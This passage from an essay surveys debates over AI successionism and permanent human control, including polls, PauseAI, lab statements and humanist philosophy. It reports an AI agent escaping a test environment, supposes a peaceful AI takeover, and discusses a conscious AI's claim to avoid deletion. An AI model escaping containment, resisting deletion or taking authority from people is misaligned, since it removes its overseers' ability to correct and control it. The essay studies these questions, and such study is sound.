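### The voter poll

The Future of Life Institute released its own poll, *New Poll* (2026), with the declaration. It surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Voters chose between pairs of opposing statements and then rated individual principles.

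In the broadest pair, one statement described AI that serves people and does not replace them, with humans in charge, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies. The other described fast progress with few heavy rules, in which safety comes mainly from engineering and testing and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10, and it had the support of 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's. The result is weak evidence of support for human primacy in particular, since someone who cared only about children's safety would have made the same choice.

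On a narrower and more useful pair of options, 77 per cent wanted AI to stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop it, while 11 per cent preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. On the individual principles, 85 per cent agreed that humans should be able to understand and override AI systems, and 83 per cent wanted an off-switch. On superintelligence, 69 per cent supported the ban until there is scientific consensus, and 9 per cent opposed it.

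The published summary of the poll includes no question about conscious AI or about whether human control should be permanent, and it gives no result for the personhood principle. The question about superintelligence included a condition for ending the ban, so voters who wanted a permanent ban and voters who wanted a short delay could both agree with it. The poll is good evidence that American voters want humans in control now, but it cannot show how many of them favour permanent primacy.

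### PauseAI

PauseAI, a protest movement founded by Joep Meindertsma, also endorsed the declaration, but its own demand is provisional. PauseAI (2024) asks governments to stop the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". Today's leading models are far more powerful than GPT-4. The treaty PauseAI proposes would set up an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and new deployments.

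PauseAI accepts that the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. This is still provisional primacy, because the ban would be permanent only if the problem could not be solved. Elsewhere PauseAI describes its proposal as a temporary pause.

Its founder has set stricter conditions than the slogan suggests. In an essay arguing for a pause, Barten and Meindertsma say that development should go past the point of danger only after researchers have decisively solved the technical problem. Societies would also need a way to combine humanity's conflicting values and to limit unforeseen side effects.

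Successionism plays no part in their argument or in the proposal. Both are based on the danger of AI, and someone who hoped for a worthy successor in two centuries could support the pause as a way for humanity to survive until then. The demand for democratic control does imply that people will still be in charge once the pause ends, but PauseAI's reason for it, that a superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control, is about which humans should hold the power.

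Richard Sutton's prediction of succession fails if states can agree to stop developing AI. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* makes the case for a treaty by citing those that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These treaties show that states can agree to give up a technology, although neither technology was expected to produce anything like the wealth that governments expect from AI.

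### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that some of the best-known opponents of superintelligence would accept the end of the human species. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares object only to building superintelligence too soon, although most readers will conclude from the book that nobody should ever build it. Torres says they hope that a safe superintelligence will bring about a future of digital posthumans, whom they would count as part of humanity. By that definition, humanity would survive even if our species died out after producing such descendants.

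Torres has good evidence. In a 2024 report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not concerned about replacement by a better organism: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He told Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun. He has also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have enhanced ones.

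Yudkowsky and Soares have said things that partly answer Torres. Yudkowsky told Faggella that people don't actually face this trade-off, and a forced choice in a thought experiment is poor evidence of what someone wants to happen. He also sees a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without any brain upgrades. The 2024 report said that humanity should build such systems "only once we know how to do so safely", so the view was public, even if the book leaves it out. The book does say that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak", though Torres could fairly point out that this doesn't rule out replacement by something that isn't bleak.

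Torres is therefore right that Yudkowsky does not defend permanent primacy, at least on survival. The evidence against Soares is weaker, since the most striking remarks are all Yudkowsky's. Torres also says that the two men do not care whether our species dies out, which is a stronger claim. Malo Bourgon, of the same research institute, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. His endorsement was consistent with the institute's position, because a ban that ends when superintelligence is safe and controllable is close to what the institute has asked for.

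Torres wants a permanent ban for two reasons. The first, which Torres takes from Yampolskiy, is that nobody could keep a self-improving system under control indefinitely. This reason would no longer apply if somebody found a way. The second is that even a controllable superintelligence would lead to a posthuman future, and that "we should value our species as an end in itself". This reason is secular and would apply permanently.

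### The companies in November 2026

In October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society, and he urged his listeners to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that insiders agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and presented the views as his own, not necessarily OpenAI's.

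On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, they say, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease.

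Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that in "life-critical" cases people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and had sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Her report also quoted recent statements against giving up control, though rival executives had not criticised Anthropic by name. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, had cited Genesis in saying that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the earth.

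Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that handing over government is "a terrible idea". He argued that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security, and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might also be quicker.

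This argument supports permanent human authority because it would hold even if AI governed better. It fits his remark about life-critical cases reasonably well, since a parliament can let machines drive and still write the traffic laws. An economy in which AI systems decide who gets what is harder to describe as a task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. The distinction may also weaken as parliament relies more on AI. If AI systems draft the budget, forecast its effects and advise each member on how to vote, parliament still governs, but it may do little more than approve what the systems propose.

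Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that if building superintelligence meant giving up human control of the future, they would rather not build it, and asked every leading lab to make the same commitment.

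Altman and Brockman's proposal, like the Pro-Human AI Declaration, combines a lasting rule with temporary limits. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, so enhancing humans would be one way to allow more capable AI. Control is a separate requirement. In a line quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match people's, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who cared only about good results would not object to such an AI, so the warning suggests that Altman and Brockman value human authority for its own sake, or else doubt that anyone could be sure the alignment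 was perfect.

The OpenAI post says less about enforcement. It does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It does have an answer to the charge of sloganeering, since it says that an AI agent's escape from a closed test environment led OpenAI to suspend work on its strongest models in September. On the day of the post, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also slow down, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

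Anthropic gives a different reason from Amodei's for its instructions to its own models. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, the company asks Claude generally to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. The company's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason would no longer apply if researchers could examine a model's values and found them sound, but Amodei's argument from self-determination still would. Although only Amodei said "never", the two positions are compatible, because the constitution concerns how Claude should behave and Amodei was writing about how societies should govern themselves.

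## Secular humanist arguments

### Fei-Fei Li and human-centred AI

Like Amodei's appeal to self-determination, human-centred AI does not depend on God. It is an approach to design and policy in which developers build AI to serve and assist people rather than replace them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, founding co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is a leading advocate. She led ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012. In September 2026 the chip company AMD announced that it would buy her start-up, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion and make her its chief scientist.

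In a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, Li said that AI is a tool and tools have no independent values, so the people who develop and govern AI are responsible for what it does. She asks them to consider its effects on individuals, then on communities, then on society. The same system might cure diseases but also take away someone's job or worsen bias against a neighbourhood. In *Teaching AI to Learn as Humans Do* (2026), in the same publication, she extends the responsibility to ordinary people as well as technologists.

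Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* includes the argument that machines could return some dignity to elderly people who do not want another person to help them in the bathroom, and to the women who spend years on unpaid care. In this sense of dignity, a designer can give it back or take it away. The Vatican uses the word to mean a worth that nobody can lose, so the two could disagree about whether a badly designed robot has damaged anyone's dignity.

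Li wants governments to fund universities and the public sector. In a conversation with the historian Stephen Kotkin, which the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 published as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she said that higher productivity does not by itself spread wealth and opportunity, and that teachers are being left behind. She also wants lawyers, ethicists and policymakers to work with engineers on defences against deepfakes.

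All of this concerns how people should build and govern AI now. Li comes closer to addressing the long term in an interview with Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. According to the Chinese transcript in 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she dislikes the word "replace" and would rather people thought of AI as enhancing humans, which she says is at least what she hopes AI will be. That hope doesn't settle what should happen if AI becomes something else. An interview by Zhao (2025) comes closest to a permanent claim, saying that AI "is, and will remain, a tool" and that the steering wheel must always be in human hands. But those words come from Zhao's summary, and Li's own argument covers only machines that have no values of their own.

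Calling AI a tool also rules out very little, because a weapon under human command is still a tool. In 2018 Li said that weaponised AI went against her principles. In November 2026 she said that war has always used the latest tools (Gioino, 2026, *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*).

The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk (2025), in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy*, complains more broadly that humanist language often protects the status quo. He calls one form of this "nominal legal humanism", in which institutions formally put human beings at the centre of the law but do nothing substantial about it. American courts say that copyright is about human authors, but publishers and other intermediaries usually get the money. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, which may mean that a person approves decisions he cannot evaluate.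 JD Vance, the US vice-president, promised in a Paris speech that AI "will never replace human beings", and also called for deregulation.

As these examples suggest, readers can test anyone who claims to support human-centred AI by asking who would gain a right, a duty or money as a result. Li's call for public funding passes that test better than Vance's promise, which committed nobody to anything. The examples do not show that human-centred AI is a bad aim.

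### Bernard Williams and the human prejudice

Li does not explain why humans should come first. The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so he rejects both the idea that humans matter most from that point of view and the conclusion that they are insignificant. In his view, things are important to particular beings, and there is no viewpoint outside all of them from which to rank species.

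Some philosophers try to construct an impartial viewpoint by imagining an observer who feels everyone's joys and sufferings at once. Williams replies that anyone who took in all the suffering on earth would find it unbearable and might want to destroy the planet. On his view, people can cope with the world only because they care about some things more than others. One thing they care about is whether someone is human, and "she's a human being" is a reason to help a stranger, whatever her abilities. This view also allows for compassion for animals, as one of the concerns humans have.

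If Williams is right, successionists cannot appeal to a scale of value that humans are obliged to accept. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AIs make most high-stakes decisions and that their values change as they reflect. That proposal is most attractive if reflection brings any mind, human or not, closer to the same moral truth. Williams would ask for whom the result was better. A successionist could answer that it was better for the AIs, who would enjoy it. Williams can accept that answer, but he denies that it gives humans a decisive reason to make way.

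Williams tests his view by imagining benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are much wiser than humans and might want to manage our affairs for our own good. In a more disturbing version, they study human history, conclude that our prejudices are incurable and decide that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams does not look for a mistake in their reasoning. He thinks the question left for a human being is "Which side are you on?", and that people who helped the aliens remove humanity would be betraying their own kind.

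The vote on giving a wise AI final authority resembles the version with the managers. Williams gives the minority a respectable reason to vote against it. Even if they accept that the AI is wise, they may want humans to keep control of human life. But the majority are human too, and can say they are on humanity's side, as a family is on a patient's side when it sends for a surgeon. So loyalty to humans doesn't settle who should be in charge of pursuing their good.

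To oppose the handover, Williams's supporters have to add that self-government is part of what is good for humans. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) argues in *Handing over humanity* that even optimistic visions of life under a benevolent superintelligence leave little room for self-determination. She describes a man at a large AI lab who told her, with surprising calm, that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, and that this was still much better than everyone dying. If Teslo is right, people would lose something in the handover even if the AI governed perfectly. The majority might still accept that loss, so under Williams's argument humans may keep authority forever but do not have to.

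### Does the same argument excuse racism?

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word "speciesism" widely known, holds that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it, so species is as irrelevant as skin colour. The objection to Williams is that his argument works just as well with "white" in place of "human". A slaveholder in 1850 could have agreed that there is no cosmic ranking of the races, said that white people happen to care more about white people, and asked a white abolitionist which side he was on. Singer pointed out that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it makes any doubt look like disloyalty. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who defends human enhancement, drew the same parallel in a 2009 essay on what ordinary people would owe to enhanced ones.

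The objection is powerful because the abolitionist was right to look past his own group to what slaves were suffering, and nobody now thinks he should have been more loyal to that group. If an AI could suffer, a person who ignored its suffering out of loyalty to humans would seem to be making the slaveholder's mistake.

Williams replies that racists seldom offer skin colour as a reason by itself. They say that the other race is stupid or dangerous, and their case fails when these claims prove false. The reason "She's a human being" does not depend on any such claim. Williams is right about most racists, but his reply doesn't answer the objection, since a racist who admitted that he had no further reason would still be wrong.

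Bernard Williams had a better reply in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The only question about animals, he wrote, is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot take part in the discussion. Women and black people always could, but racists and sexists refused to listen to them. This difference is real, but it does little to justify primacy over a conscious AI that can explain what it wants, object to its treatment and keep an agreement. Such an AI would be more like the people who were ignored than like an animal, so Williams's best reply is weakest in the case that matters most for permanent primacy.

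The comparison with race also counts against successionists. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares hopes for a posthuman future with twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked groups within the human species. Successionists can reply that the eugenicists' rankings were false and their methods cruel, whereas a worthy successor really would be better and could take over peacefully. But even if one nation really were wiser and kinder than its neighbour, few people would say that the neighbour should stop having children and leave its land to the better nation. A people's claim to continue does not seem to depend on being better than others, and it is hard to see why humanity's claim should.

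### Samuel and Vallor's new humanism

Sigal Samuel and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, accept part of Singer's criticism. Vallor told Samuel in an interview that earlier humanists were wrong to deny that other living things could have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. They also idealized a wholly independent, rational individual who was implicitly male and white. Some people now go further and decide that humans can be left out altogether. Vallor thinks they misunderstand the original error, which was to forget that people depend on a much larger living system and that their value is tied to that of other creatures. In her view, correcting this error gives no reason to discard humans.

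Samuel and Vallor do not treat human nature as fixed, and Samuel criticizes religious teaching for doing so. Her examples of how people alter themselves include fasting, meditation, glasses and antidepressants. Vallor borrows the term "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. As far as anyone knows, only humans must decide each morning whether to live differently from the day before or keep the promises they have made. On this account, a technology can change people a great deal without threatening their humanity, so long as they keep making such decisions.

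This helps to explain why Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she argues that such language erases what is most important about being human. A program can be superhuman at chess, but there is no score for deciding what sort of person to be. Her account also gives a voter in the test case some reason to hesitate, because a society that could never take back its authority could keep its promise to the AI but could no longer decide to live differently.

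Samuel said she could be excited by a future containing many kinds of minds, including animals, augmented humans and conscious AIs. Vallor agreed and said that nothing in her humanism rules it out. Vallor has no principled reason to think a machine mind is impossible, but she does not regard Claude as one. She calls it a language model built to role-play a mind, and she objects to companies that sell such products as though machine minds already existed.

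People can welcome a conscious AI without having a duty to create one. Daniel Faggella's position requires something closer to a duty, since he thinks the unrealised joys of a successor give humanity a strong reason to build it. Samuel and Vallor's humanism includes no such duty, and it also claims much less than permanent primacy. Samuel and Vallor insist that humans may stay and help decide what happens next, but they don't put human interests above those of a conscious AI or require that humans always have the final say.

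Torres thinks Samuel's definition of AI successionists is too narrow. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), Torres extends the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares to many others in Silicon Valley. Samuel's definition leaves them out because the successors they want are transformed humans, such as people whose minds have been uploaded to computers. The criticism is awkward for Samuel because she agrees that "human" has never been a fixed category. She could reply that what matters is whether people who do not want to be transformed can go on living and having children as they are. That would distinguish adding a new way of life from replacing the existing one, but it would not satisfy Torres if everyone freely chose to upload.

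### The forest and the right to defend one's own

Another argument against successionism is a reply to the claim that whatever is good about humans could exist in AI in greater quantity. In an analogy, a walker meets a forest successionist who offers to replace the wood with greener plastic plants and drones that sing more loudly than birds. The walker says he prefers real plants. Asked what he likes about them, he says that they grow, smell nice, shelter insects and rustle in the wind, and the successionist promises more of each. The walker can still refuse, because he never agreed that his list was complete.

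Love and happiness are harder to define than a forest. Nobody has described either precisely enough for a machine to maximise the description without risk of losing something, and maximising popular substitutes, such as complexity, would give absurd results. The fact that people keep choosing something after trying it is not a reason to start, as fentanyl addiction shows. The same applies when successionists argue that people who tried an intensified version of love or happiness would keep choosing it.

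Some successionists are moved by the beauty of mathematics, which can make human life look small and untidy. That feeling is evidence that it is good for someone to contemplate mathematics, but not that mathematical order would have value if nobody were there to contemplate it. This argument works well against people who would be content with an intricate but unconscious universe, but not at all against Faggella, whose successor has to be conscious.

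Readers have objected that plastic makes the example too easy, since loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast and technology might bring such trees back. One of these readers would gladly see redwoods replace many poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too. That view seems sensible for forests, and applied to minds it favours adding new kinds but doesn't support removing the only humans there are. The movements for women's rights and animal welfare similarly extended moral consideration to more beings without withdrawing it from those who already had it.

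Opponents of successionism also argue that people have a right to defend their own. On this view, people may keep their place in the universe and resist attempts to take it, even if someone has proved that another arrangement would be better, just as a homeowner may keep her house without showing that she makes the best possible use of it.

One objection is that AIs could claim the same right to pursue their own ends without justifying them. An AI would then be free to try to take the whole universe, the founders of AI companies would be free to ignore every argument against building it, and the strongest party would win. A defender can answer that a right to keep what one has does not include a right to take what others have, just as a homeowner's right to lock her door does not entitle a burglar to break in. This answers the worry about conquest, but it also protects a conscious AI that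 wants to keep its memories or avoid deletion, so it cannot support unlimited human control over AIs.

This argument helps less against a peaceful takeover. Suppose people willingly sell their land to AIs, hire them for every job and follow their advice on how to vote, until humans control almost nothing. This differs from a break-in because people agreed to each step. To prevent it, humans would need a collective right to forbid such sales, even by people who want to make them. That right would be as hard to justify as overruling the majority in the test case.

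### Attachment to one's own kind

In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery bases her case on a preference for her own kind, like the love of one's family. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she would not let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She expects most people to share this preference, so they could work together to prevent humanity's end without first agreeing on a moral theory.

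She describes the preference as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he has a hardwired wish to hurt those who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another reader thought the comparison unfair, since the wish to hurt people undermines one's other aims and love of one's own kind need not. The first reader answered that such love might undermine them too, if a world full of humans left no room for conscious AIs and the joy and variety they could bring. He is right that a person must endorse an instinct on reflection, not just have it. But many people do endorse their love of their families on reflection, while accepting that it has limits.

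The same reader's more troubling point was that humans can love beings who are not their kin. He would want to meet a successor before accepting it, and to feel the same delight he feels when watching a child learn. If most people came to love AIs in that way, Panickssery's argument would give them no reason to put humans first. Her defence of human survival has no end date, but it depends on people remaining especially attached to humans.

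She is also more open to change than her title suggests. She could perhaps accept a perfect simulation in which her uploaded family evolved at enormous speed, provided that everyone along the way had an equally real life. She values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is unsure about editing her own genes step by step until she became her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on and endorse each step. She wants to preserve a line of descent in which each generation accepts the next. Some of the uploaded posthumans who alarm Torres might belong to such a line.

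For people who do not share her attachment, *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* addresses an imaginary reader who cares about the long-term flourishing of intelligence but has no initial preference about its form. The argument starts with evolution, in which countless generations of living things produced slightly better versions of themselves. This long history is some evidence that the human line can adapt and last, and a newly designed AI has no comparable history. But an AI civilisation that had flourished for a million years would have one, so an impartial reader who accepted this evidence for humanity would have to be willing to reconsider in that case.
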